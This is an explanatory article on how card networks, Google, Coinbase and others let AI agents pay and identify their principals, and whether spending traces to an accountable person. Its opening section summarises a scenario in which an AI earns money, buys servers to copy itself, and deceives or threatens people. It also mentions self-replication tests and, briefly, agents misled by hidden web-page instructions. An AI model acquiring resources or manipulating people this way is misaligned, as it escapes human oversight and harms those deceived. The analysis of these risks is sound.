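# Payment and identity protocols for AI agents, and whether they tie an agent's spending to an accountable person

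## Why can an AI agent not simply pay as a remote worker does?

Payment and identity protocols for AI agents are shared technical rules that let software pay on someone's behalf and let a shop or bank find out whose software it is dealing with. An AI agent here is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as purchases, over several steps with limited human input. Its principal is the person or company it acts for and whose money it spends. Card networks, payment companies, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase have all published such protocols since 2025. Use is still light. Mastercard's chief executive spoke of "early days" when the company reported its third quarter of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026) cites data in which more than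 half of shoppers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy on its own.

### The remote-worker argument

Most of the interest in AI agents that can pay comes from commerce, but they also bear on an older argument about what an AI could do without a body. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. Such an AI could earn money, for instance by trading, and use it to buy or rent hardware to run more copies of itself. It could also persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for it. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes a similar idea in his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where the AI could order materials and direct humans through the same interfaces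 as anyone who works virtually. He answers the objection that it would have no body by pointing out that people already do plenty on behalf of others they have never met. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts acquiring money or computing power among the four abilities an AI would need to replicate itself in the wild, and tests for it.

AI agents already pay people for errands on a small scale through the website RentAHuman, where they post tasks such as checking that a shop address is real. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site at its launch as probably a joke. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) later reported the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but this figure measures how many people are willing to work and is weak evidence of how much work agents have bought.

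The usual explanation is that an AI agent, unlike a remote worker, has no legal identity or bank account. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that because software has no birth certificate, passport or social security number, it cannot use ordinary financial services or enter a binding agreement unless a legal entity sponsors it. Setting up a shell company or a trust for the software does not help much, because either one still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

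This objection is good against an AI that acts in its own name, but much weaker against one that acts through somebody else's. Karnofsky's scenario is of the second kind, because the servers would officially belong to the human ally. RentAHuman is a less dramatic example, since the agent usually belongs to a company or developer who connected it to the site. The Decoder reported at the launch that workers received stablecoins, which are digital tokens on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. By the time JURIST's contributor looked at the payment page, payments were settled through ordinary card and bank-transfer systems.

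Many human remote workers cannot get paid either, and for them too the obstacle is an identity check. When the same contributor, a lawyer in Iran, registered as a worker, he learned from the site that paid tasks were not available in his country.

### Three barriers

"An AI can't have a bank account" conflates three difficulties with different causes and remedies: holding an account, proving authority for a payment, and being accepted by the merchant.

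The legal obstacle is holding an account. A bank or other regulated firm must make a know-your-customer (KYC) check before it opens one. The American rule, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. Every bank must also have a written programme for these checks, and FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021) tells bank examiners how to assess it. A corporation, partnership or trust can also be the customer, and gives a place of business instead of a home address. But software is none of these, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, asks who the "customer" is when an agent transacts by itself from a wallet or an account.

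Meow, an American financial technology firm that works through a partner bank, advertises that agents can now open bank accounts, but its own instructions still require a human to complete the identity checks. *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes a procedure in which the agent reads the company's incorporation papers, fills in the application and submits it. A human supplies photo identification for everyone who may sign, names anyone who owns 25% or more of the business, accepts the legal terms and follows a link to an identity check, which may ask for a selfie. Archetype, which has invested in Meow and so has reason to promote it, acknowledges in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) that the human or the verified company remains the legal account holder.

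Once an account exists, the second barrier is proving authority for a payment, which means showing that the account holder wants that particular payment to go through. Banks rely on passwords, one-time codes sent to a phone and, increasingly, passkeys, which are secrets that a phone or laptop stores and uses only after its owner gives a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. An agent can type a password, but it cannot supply a fingerprint, and it gets the code only if the user hands over access to the phone's messages. Even when an agent passes every check, the organisation on the other side does not know, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, whether the customer authorised the agent at all, how far the authority goes, or whether today's agent is the one that the customer set up.

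Merchants may also refuse to deal with an agent, a barrier that people outside retail tend to forget. Shops run software that blocks bots because bots test stolen cards, copy prices and buy up scarce goods. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post for the internet security company Cloudflare, explain that websites have judged automated visitors by their network address and the name the program declares, both of which a bot can fake. Helpful and hostile shopping agents therefore look alike. Some merchants refuse even agents they can recognise. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a report from November 2026, says that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse from making purchases, and that United Airlines said it would keep personal AI assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart took the opposite approach. Better identification will therefore help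 only where the merchant is willing to sell to agents.

### An ordinary card payment

Suppose someone buys a $60 lamp online. The buyer, called the cardholder, types a card number, expiry date and security code into the checkout page. The merchant sends these details and the amount to its own bank, usually through a payment processor. The merchant's bank passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which uses the first digits of the card number to route it to the bank that issued the card, known as the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open and has at least $60 available, and its fraud software compares the purchase with the cardholder's habits. The issuer then approves or declines the charge, and its response returns to the merchant by the same route, normally within seconds. If the charge is approved, the issuer later sends the money, less fees, to the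 merchant's bank.

Nearly every step of a card payment is designed for a human buyer. Before the purchase, the issuer has already checked the identity of a person, or of a company with people behind it. The merchant's bot filter is designed for visitors who scroll and click as people do. Fraud software compares the purchase with a person's habits. If the purchase looks odd, the issuer may ask the cardholder to enter a one-time code or approve the charge in the bank's app, and European law requires this kind of check for many online payments. If the charge is disputed a month later, the outcome depends largely on whether the cardholder made the purchase, which is unclear when an agent placed the order.

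The documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from the problem that payment systems assume "a human is directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". It lists three things that become uncertain when an agent clicks instead: whether the user authorized that purchase, whether the request reflects what the user meant, and who is accountable for a mistake. The basic card message contains very little information that could resolve these questions. Knowing the card number is most of the evidence that the buyer is the cardholder, so an agent or a thief with the number looks like the cardholder to the issuer.

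### Signatures, keys and substitute numbers

The attempts to repair this draw on two techniques, both much older than AI agents.

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes $60 to $600 after signing, the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has. Passkeys use digital signatures, with the private key stored on the phone and only the public key stored by the website.

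Checking a signature shows which key signed, but not who controls the key or whether the signer understood what it was signing. To link a key to a person, someone must vouch for the connection, as a bank does when it links a passkey to a customer whose passport it has seen. A crypto wallet omits this step. It is a key pair that, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*, "exists independently of human identity", and whoever has the private key can move the money.

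Tokenization replaces the card number with a substitute. The network issues a different number, the token, and keeps the record that links it to the real card. The merchant sees and stores only the token, and the network looks up the true account when a charge arrives. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay have worked like this for years. The network can restrict a token to one device or one shop, so that a thief who copies it gets little use from it, and can cancel it without replacing the card. Tokenization hides the number from the merchant but hides nobody from the issuer, which still charges a named customer. (These tokens have nothing to do with stablecoins, despite the shared word.)

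### How agents paid before 2025

Before 2025, an agent that needed to pay used a human's means of payment or crypto. Most simply, the user gave it a card number or let it operate a browser in which a card was already on file. This worked unless the issuer asked for a code or the shop's filter detected a bot. It also let the agent spend up to the full credit limit at any shop that took the card, even though a hidden instruction on a web page might mislead it. Issuers could not see that an agent was involved, and they still struggle to. Mint reports that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents to which customers give their card details, while executives at other large banks call spotting the bots difficult to impossible.

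Some users shared a login instead. An agent with the password to a shop or bank account can do everything its owner can, including changing the delivery address, and the records show only the owner. To withdraw permission, the owner has to change the password. Open banking offered a tidier form of access. Under its rules, banks let outside software connect to an account with the customer's consent. David Birch's *Bots and bank accounts* (2024) describes a plug-in that Mike Kelly, a British specialist, used to link ChatGPT to his own bank account. Birch argues that an AI cannot open an account but nothing stops it from using one.

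A crypto wallet required neither a bank account nor a password. An agent's software could create the key pair itself and pay in stablecoins with no identity check, but few ordinary shops accepted them. There was also no card issuer to decline a suspicious charge or reverse a mistaken one, and anyone who stole the private key could take the money.

### The launches of 2025 and two readings of them

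The first wave of protocols arrived within about six months. Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce at the end of April 2025. In May, Coinbase released x402, for stablecoin payments over the web, and Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, for recognising automated visitors. Google published AP2 in September, and at the end of the month OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol with a checkout inside ChatGPT. Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol in October.

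On one reading, these systems take away the remote worker's advantage. The best-known advocate of this view is Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase. He wrote in March 2026 that agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet". *When AI agents start making payments* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him with some unease. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) sets out the argument that agents will pay in crypto because they fail KYC checks, which a wallet made from a private key doesn't require. Armstrong was promoting a product, since Coinbase had launched wallets for agents the month before. He is right about how wallets work, but software can hold a key without owning the money, and in PYMNTS's account of Coinbase's wallets, the agent spends within limits that a user sets.

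On a rival reading, the protocols tie each payment to a principal more firmly than a borrowed card did. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identification to mean tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and they compare it to KYC. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check to identify the legal person ultimately behind an agent, who remains accountable. These are proposals, so they are poor evidence of what the protocols do. Card companies use similar language. Rai (2026), in *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, reports that Visa's head in India, Rishi Chhabra, told a conference that agents must stay within the consumer's limits and that transactions must be traceable from beginning to end. Card companies also have a commercial motive. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the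 Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in business payments is passing to whoever determines what the software may do.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. An agent that spends a verified person's money does not need to pass KYC, because its principal already has. It does need a way to prove its authority and be accepted by the merchant, and a protocol could remove both of those barriers without changing the KYC requirement. The first reading holds fully only if a payment can go through from end to end without anyone having passed an identity check. That is unlikely with a card, because every charge has an issuer and a named customer behind it, but it might be possible with a wallet whose key is held by the software. Even when a payment can be traced to a named person, that person may not be liable. JURIST warns that an agent with a broad goal can give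 someone an illegal instruction that its principal did not write or see and could not have foreseen.

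## How do Visa and Mastercard let an agent pay by card?

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce a day later. Both leave the ordinary card payment largely unchanged. The merchant still sends a number and an amount, and the issuer still approves or declines. The main difference is that the agent submits an agentic token instead of the cardholder's own number. The token is a substitute number that the card network ties to one agent and one cardholder and that works only within limits. Mastercard (2025) described these tokens as a development of the ones it already used for contactless phone payments and saved cards. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* (2025) calls the equivalent "AI-Ready Cards".

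### Admitting the agent provider

Before a customer can enrol a card, the agent provider must join the card network's programme. Visa's developer guide describes two ways to do this. A company with a single branded agent can hold its own identifier as a "token requestor", which entitles it to ask Visa for tokens. Other companies can go through an intermediary, which holds the identifier and registers each provider it serves. That registration must include the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a business number such as a tax ID or details of its relationship with a merchant's bank. Naming a contact person is optional. Software that belonged to no company could not truthfully complete the registration, but a newly formed company with few assets probably could.

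Visa also approves each move from test data to live payments. The provider must register its agent in a Visa registry so Visa can check the agent's signature whenever the agent asks for payment details. Merchants can recognise the same agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a system of signed web requests.

Mastercard certifies agents too. Its merchant guide, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, lists what certification covers: whether the agent confirms the customer's identity and obtains explicit authorization, uses tokens instead of raw card data, records accurately what the customer asked for, and follows privacy rules. An agent that passes goes into a registry that merchants can consult. The list is mostly about how the provider treats customers and their data, and includes no test of whether a dishonest website could trick the agent.

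An agent doesn't need certification to pay by card, because it can type in its owner's real card number. Open-source agents that people run on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, have no credentials from a card network. Mastercard tells merchants to expect these agents, apply their usual fraud checks, and not block them only because they lack credentials. The safeguards that follow apply only to agents whose providers have joined a card network's program.

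### Verifying the cardholder

This time, an agent buys the $60 lamp for the customer. The customer first adds a card in the agent's app, entering the number, billing address and security code. In Visa's system, the provider's app collects these details at enrolment. Mastercard tells merchants that agents never handle raw card details, which is a fair description of what happens at the shop but not of this step. The app passes the details to Visa, which creates the token and sends back a reference to it. The app keeps only that reference, and the agent cannot buy anything with the token yet.

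The issuer can then approve the enrolment, refuse it, or demand more proof. If it demands more proof, the customer chooses from the methods on offer, such as a code by text message or email, a switch to the bank's own app, or a phone call. In one of Visa's products for developers, the card stays "pending" until the customer passes an identity check. The customer then creates a passkey on their phone or laptop. If passkey creation fails, the provider can't set up a purchase unless Visa has approved its service to work without passkeys. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for merchants, shows the whole sequence as five short screens, the last of which asks the customer to approve a purchase.

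Mastercard's sequence differs slightly. In one of its developer services, Mastercard generates a code, the issuer delivers it to the cardholder, and the cardholder types it into the app requesting to use the token. The service works with every type of Mastercard token.

Nobody runs a new KYC check during this process. The issuer ran one when it opened the account, and the code goes to a phone number or email address the issuer already has on file. Enrolment therefore links the agent to a customer whom a bank has identified, so the agent provider does not have to identify them. The link depends on the customer's control of the phone. Someone who has stolen both card and phone might pass, and so might an agent that can read its user's text messages, though the passkey makes both harder. Visa also accepts prepaid cards, and shops sell some of these, such as gift cards, without asking for a name.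 Those cards may fail at this step, because an issuer with no contact details on file would have nowhere to send a code.

### Setting limits and making the purchase

Even after these checks, an agent with the token has to ask Visa for payment details each time it buys something, and those details work for only one amount at one merchant. Juspay, an Indian payment company that connects agents to Visa, says the customer first chooses the product and a saved card, then confirms with a passkey, and only then does the system set up the payment instruction.

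According to Visa's overview of the product, Visa compares the agent's request for payment details with the instruction that the customer authenticated, and later compares the merchant's charge with the agent's request. If the customer approved $60, a request for $600 should fail the first comparison, and a $600 charge from the shop should fail the second. Neither comparison would catch an agent that ordered the wrong lamp if the shop and price were correct.

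Even matching the merchant takes some work, because a shop may use one name on its website and appear under another in its bank's messages. Visa acknowledged in the same overview that the system needs a way to link the two names. The product was still in development then, so Visa may have solved this since.

Mastercard lets providers limit a token to a single use, one merchant or a set period. Merchants can also receive a record of the customer's intent, including the basket's contents, the spending limit and the dates when the permission is valid (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a signed version of such a record. If the customer wants the agent to buy a lamp only when the price falls, the agent must verify the cardholder when it takes the instruction. No one verifies the cardholder again when the agent buys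 the lamp, possibly weeks later.

The agent types the token into the ordinary card field, and the checkout form treats it as a normal card number. The charge then takes the usual route to the issuer. Merchants like this because they have nothing to rebuild, but it also means they have to check the agent's signature separately if they want to know whether a visitor is a certified agent. Mastercard promised at launch that customers, issuers and merchants would all be able to recognise an agent's transactions, though for merchants this depends on whether they have set up the signature check.

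The issuer recognises an agent's charge by its token, so Mastercard forbids agents to use a card that the customer has already saved with the shop. With a saved card, the issuer would see a normal purchase and the network could not apply the right risk controls. Mastercard tells merchants they don't need to do anything about this rule because the agents handle it, so the rule depends on the agent provider obeying it.

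Agent payments also usually skip 3-D Secure, the system card issuers use to ask online shoppers for a code or an app approval. According to Mastercard, agents typically fail this challenge because they cannot complete it on the cardholder's behalf. Mastercard advises merchants to skip the challenge for certified agents, or to continue if it fails and not treat the failure as a sign of fraud. A newer version can send the request straight to the cardholder's banking app, but support is still spreading. For now, the agent provider is responsible for checking the cardholder earlier in the process. The issuer has to trust that the provider did this properly, though a passkey gives the issuer better evidence than the provider's word.

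The issuer then approves or declines the charge as it would any other, but it knows that an agent is paying. Visa reports the outcome to the agent provider.

### Withdrawing permission, and whose name is on record

A customer who changes their mind can use Visa's function for cancelling an instruction, which stops one planned purchase. Suspending or deleting the token stops the agent from using that card at all. Mastercard also lets developers build in a way for cardholders to revoke consent they gave earlier. The broadest measure would be for the network to remove the agent provider from its registry. Visa checks the agent's signature each time it releases payment details, so this should cut off all of that provider's customers at once. None of these measures reverses a completed purchase.

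Each step leaves a record with somebody's name in it.

| Step | Who checks what | Who is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Provider joins | The network checks the company's details and its procedures | The agent provider, and any intermediary that registered it |
| Customer adds a card | The issuer checks that its customer agrees | The cardholder |
| Customer approves a purchase | The agent provider collects the approval, often with a passkey | The cardholder and the agent provider |
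| Merchant charges the token | The network compares the charge with the limits; the issuer checks funds and fraud risk | The cardholder, the agent provider and the merchant |
| Customer or bank withdraws permission | The network stops honouring the token | Whoever asked for the change |

Fourez and Haymond (2025), in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, promise that customers will be able to see which agent acted for them and where it bought the goods. This is much better than a shared password and tells an investigator whom to ask, but who pays for a mistake depends on the rules for disputed charges. Mastercard tells merchants that those rules apply to agents' purchases as they do to any other.

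### When the principal is a company

Agent Pay suits purchases that a person could have made themselves, like the lamp. It works poorly for an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases, because each card charge requires its own request to the issuer, and the fees can easily exceed a price of a fraction of a cent. Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June 2026 to handle these tiny purchases. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying data from a website piece by piece.

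The principal here is usually a business. Mastercard's product page gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. Its agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit and choosing to fund it from a card, a credit facility or a stablecoin wallet. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that carries out fixed rules, records the authorization. The agent then pays each supplier with signed vouchers. A supplier can check a voucher's signature immediately, without contacting a bank, and later submits a batch of vouchers to be paid in ordinary money or stablecoins. Mastercard guarantees the settlement, so a supplier doesn't have to judge whether an unfamiliar agent can pay.

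The owner approves the plan once and may never look at the individual payments, but the authority to make them still comes from the business that set the budget. In a quotation published with the launch, Bryce Ferguson of the wallet company Turnkey, a Mastercard partner, spoke of agents moving value "without any human in the loop" (Mastercard, 2026), which is a fair description of each small payment.

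It is less clear who vouches for the agent. According to The Paypers, the business issues credentials to its own agents and decides what they may buy, and merchants can identify the business that an agent is acting for. But Mastercard's product page refers to "network-issued credentials", which suggests that Mastercard issues them. Both could be true if Mastercard vouches for the business and the business vouches for its agents, as an employer does when it hands out company cards. If the business pays by card, the card issuer knows who it is, but if it pays from a stablecoin wallet, there may be no such institution. In its announcement, Mastercard promises credentials for every agent but doesn't specify what identity check the business must pass.

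Mastercard tested the service in Singapore with Antom, the merchant payment arm of Ant International. In the pilot, an AI agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, using the service's functions for credentials, spending policy and payment authorization. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the companies had completed the pilot, which followed a live demonstration at Cloudflare Connect, the internet security company's conference. Both show that the parts work together under supervision, but not how the controls perform when a company runs hundreds of agents without close supervision.

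### Why Mastercard rejects one-time card numbers

A simpler way to limit an agent's spending is to give it a virtual card. A payment company can issue a new card number for a single purchase, with a cap such as $60. The card works at almost any shop that takes cards online, and the number is useless to a thief who copies it after the purchase.

Mastercard nevertheless does not accept virtual card numbers as a lasting solution. The Paypers reported that on Mastercard's third-quarter 2026 earnings call, chief executive Michael Miebach said the company backs full tokenization, through Agent Pay or an equivalent. The company described virtual numbers as payment processors' choice and an interim step towards tokens.

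The best argument for this position is Mastercard's argument against saved cards. A one-time number can look like any other card to the network, with nothing to show that an agent is buying or which agent it is. The customer's bank may learn even less. If the payment company issues the virtual card and then collects the money from the customer's usual card, the bank may see a payment to that company but not to the lamp shop. But the company that issued the number knows why it did so and can refuse any charge above the cap. The customer therefore gets much the same protection against overspending as with a token, but a token also lets the network and the customer's bank see the agent.

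Mastercard also has money at stake. It told analysts on the same call that it sees room to charge for new uses for agents, and it is adapting its own tokenization platform to serve them. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026), control of the token service, which combines identity, authorization and payment details, is the strategic prize in this market. Mastercard does not object to virtual cards in general, and it sells them to companies with adjustable spending controls. One example in its launch announcement was a small textile firm whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a "virtual corporate card token".

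### How far it has got

Card networks' announcements mix cards that an agent could use with purchases that an agent has made. By 30 September 2025, Mastercard had enabled Agent Pay for Citi and US Bank customers, and it planned to extend the service to all its American cardholders by mid-November and to the rest of the world soon afterwards. This made a very large number of people eligible, but it isn't evidence that many of them had an agent that could use the service, or wanted one.

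Most of the reported purchases come from trials. Mastercard lists live transactions in Thailand with Krungthai Card and in Latin America with the bank Santander. It also worked with Antom to have an agent buy a cup of coffee on instructions the customer had given in advance. These purchases used real money, but the coffee purchase was closer to a demonstration than to a service.

Visa runs its trials through a programme called Agentic Ready. In the first phase, which began earlier in 2026, card issuers test purchases that agents make with the issuers' credit and debit cards. More than 175 are taking part across 45 markets, according to The Paypers. On 18 November 2026 Visa opened the programme to merchants, their banks and the companies that process their payments, with over 140 participants. Visa describes most of them as exploring, testing or preparing. The payment company Adyen, for instance,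 is working on how to recognise an agent's transactions and feed that information into its fraud tools.

A few participants have gone further. Worldline, a European payment processor, says it completed live purchases from start to finish in several countries, including Germany, in the summer of 2026. Billtrust, which handles payments between businesses, has a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' websites. The invoice pilot may be more informative than Worldline's purchases, because someone at the paying company has already approved the bill and the agent has little left to decide.

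Ordinary use is harder to find. The clearest case is Shopify, whose Shop Pay checkout uses Agent Pay. Customers can reach the checkout through several AI platforms. On the third-quarter call, Mastercard also disclosed an agreement with OpenAI that covers Agent Pay, other payment services and Mastercard's own use of AI. The agreement could bring in far more customers than any pilot because so many people use ChatGPT, but it is too new to have shown results. Mastercard's management said that agents' purchases were growing week by week but were not yet significant overall.

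Surveys of shoppers are a poor guide to whether people will let agents buy for them. PYMNTS reports research with the payment processor Worldpay in which 45% of consumers were comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase, and 95% had at least one concern about it. In other data that PYMNTS has published, only 6% would let an agent buy on its own. The figures may differ because people in the first survey pictured an agent that asks before it pays, and people in the second pictured one that doesn't.

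Visa has forecast that agents will make millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season, which would be a small share of the more than 200 billion transactions its network handles each year.

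## How does a merchant recognise an agent and the person behind it?

An agentic token shows the bank that an agent is paying, but the shop sees only a visitor filling in a form. The shop's bot filter may block the visitor before any charge reaches the bank.

The bots that most resemble a paying agent are card testers, which try one number after another at a checkout until one works. Visa prevented $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023, nearly double the year before, and bots guessing card numbers accounted for much of it, according to VentureBeat. Like these bots, a shopping agent may connect from a data centre instead of a home, move through the pages faster than a person would, and enter a card number the shop has never seen. Blocking every such visitor loses the shop sales, but relaxing the filter lets thieves in.

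A bot can fake its name and network address, so an honest agent needs another way to identify itself. Its provider could agree a password with each shop, but Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that this is impractical beyond a few partnerships.

### Signing a web request

With Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, an agent digitally signs the requests it sends to a website. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describe the method in a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced on 14 October 2025, is built on Web Bot Auth, and Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses it.

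Lohe and Allen give an example of a signed request from a shopping agent that wants to look at a page in a shop. These are its fields:

| Field | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Site and path | The shop's web address and the page | Stops anyone reusing the signature at another shop or on another page |
| Created and expires | Two times, one hour apart | Makes a copied request useless after an hour |
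| Key identifier | A short code for the agent's public key | Lets the shop find the right key |
| Algorithm | The signature method, here Ed25519 | Lets the shop run the right calculation |
| Nonce | A unique value, used once | Exposes a copy sent within the hour |
| Tag | A label for the purpose of the request | Separates browsing from paying |
| Signature | The result of signing the fields above | Fails the check if anyone has changed them |

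When the agent requests the page for the $60 lamp, Cloudflare, which handles incoming traffic for many shops, can check the request on the shop's behalf. It reads the key identifier and looks for the matching public key among those it has stored. If the key is missing, Cloudflare fetches it from a directory. Visa and Mastercard each host a directory for the agents they have registered. Cloudflare then checks the times, the nonce and the tag. Finally, it rebuilds the exact text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it. A shop can also run this check itself, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* includes sample code.

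Lohe and Allen's example uses the general Web Bot Auth tag, but the checks they list require one of two newer tags, for browsing or for paying. The example is probably simplified, but the difference could cause problems in practice because the September 2026 draft requires the general tag and lets websites discard signatures without it. A shop that follows only the draft might therefore ignore an agent that uses a card network's tag. An agent could avoid this by sending two signatures, which the draft permits.

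The example is stricter than the general method in other respects. Meunier and Major's draft does not require a nonce, and it allows a signature to cover only the site's name. Anyone who copied such a signature could use it on any page of that site until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The signature also does not cover the contents of an order form, such as the delivery address, unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents.

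### What a valid signature proves

In the general method, the request also includes a web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The shop has to look up the address and the key together. If it looked up the key alone, a dishonest agent could sign with its own valid key but give another company's address, and the shop would attribute the visit to that company.

A successful check proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The check lets the shop recognise a returning visitor and take its past behaviour into account, but an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one.

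A key in Visa's directory is better evidence, because Visa has admitted the agent provider and has its company details on file. But the signature looks the same whether the agent is doing what its user asked or following a hidden instruction on a web page. It also doesn't show that a human wanted the purchase, which signed mandates are meant to show. Lohe and Allen say their example verifies that the agent may browse for "a specific Visa cardholder", but none of its fields identifies a cardholder.

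A thief who steals an agent's private key can sign as that agent. The Web Bot Auth draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator removes the key from its directory, but each website keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its stored copy of the directory, which can take a day in the draft's example. If those who check Visa's keys store copies for as long, an agent that Visa has expelled might still look trustworthy to some shops for several hours, although Visa could already be refusing to give it payment details.

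### Intent, customer and payment

The Trusted Agent Protocol adds information that a shop needs for a sale, which Visa divides into three kinds. One is agent intent, which indicates that a trusted agent wants details of a particular product or wants to buy it. The shop can use this to let agents browse but not buy, or to give priority to those that are ready to pay.

Consumer recognition indicates whether the customer already has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before. Without it, the shop can't recognise a regular customer who sends an agent, or connect them to their past orders. Payment information is optional and lets the agent supply payment data in a form that suits the shop's checkout. According to Lohe and Allen, the shop can indicate whether it expects a network token, an ordinary guest checkout or a very small payment.

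Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* says the customer and payment data are signed separately, with the same private key as the web request. This is a third-party guide, so it is weaker evidence than Visa's own specification. If the guide is right, the signature on the customer data shows that the agent supplied it, but not that the customer or their bank confirmed it. The bank's confirmation comes from the card's enrolment, which the shop doesn't see.

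### Who decides which agents to trust

Visa and Mastercard each decide which agents go into their own directories. When the protocol launched, Visa's Rubail Birwadker told VentureBeat that approved agents meet the company's standards for trust and reliability, but he did not give the criteria or say whether approval costs anything. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. Its developer guide lists the company details a provider must submit, but these identify the provider and do not explain what would get it rejected.

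VentureBeat raised the concern that Visa could favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to exclude a competitor's agent. Shops can ignore Visa's list, so Visa cannot shut an agent out of the web. Its influence would grow if shops stopped deciding for themselves which agents to admit. When Lohe and Allen wrote, Cloudflare was planning a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. Many shops would probably welcome not having to judge agents one by one, but an agent missing from both lists would then be at a serious disadvantage.

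The general method has no such gatekeeper, because anyone with a web address can publish a key. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another working draft, sets out a format for operators to describe their agents, including their identity, purpose and how often they expect to visit. Small developers can use this format, but nothing stops an operator from publishing a false description.

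### Putting the principal in the credential

None of this verifies for the shop whom the agent is acting for. Skyfire, a payment company, launched KYAPay in June 2025 to do that. The name combines "know your agent" with payment. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), an IETF draft dated 16 November, sets out the current version. Agarwal works for Skyfire, and the draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted.

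An issuer, such as Skyfire or another company that does identity checks, verifies the principal and the agent provider, then gives the agent a signed credential for use at one shop. The example credential in the draft is valid for five minutes. The credential has separate entries for the principal, the platform that runs the agent, and the agent itself. The shop checks the issuer's signature and accepts the credential only if it already trusts that issuer. The shop can block a customer who abuses it without blocking everyone who uses the same agent provider.

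*Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) describes a credential intended to let security companies check whether a verified human authorized the agent, instead of only whether the visitor is a bot. The credential only partly establishes this. Its "human identity" entry may refer to an organization, in which case the merchant learns that a verified organization is behind the agent but not which employee gave the order. The fields for when and how a person confirmed a particular action are optional. A link to the agent's own key is also optional, and without it anyone who copies the credential can present it until it expires.

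KYAPay can also carry a payment, including an agentic token from Visa or Mastercard, so it can work alongside the card networks' systems. The draft rules out anonymous payment by requiring an issuer to verify the payer before issuing a payment credential. The issuer must also keep records of its checks and of every credential it issues. An investigator with a credential from a disputed order could therefore ask the issuer which verified person or company it belongs to. Under the draft, national law determines how long the issuer keeps the records and when it has to hand them over.

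*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar scheme before most of these products existed. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons, and uses one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third to record that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. A shop could then check whose agent it was and whether it was allowed to buy a lamp. KYAPay allows a statement of the agent's permissions but doesn't require one.

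*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information attached for anyone who deals with it. Someone harmed by an agent could then find out whom to investigate, or whom to contact to have it shut down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses ways to bind an agent's actions to a legal identity, certify how agents behave, and undo harm they cause. This covers much more than the card networks check. Both papers are proposals, and a shop cannot use them to accept a payment.

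### The privacy objection

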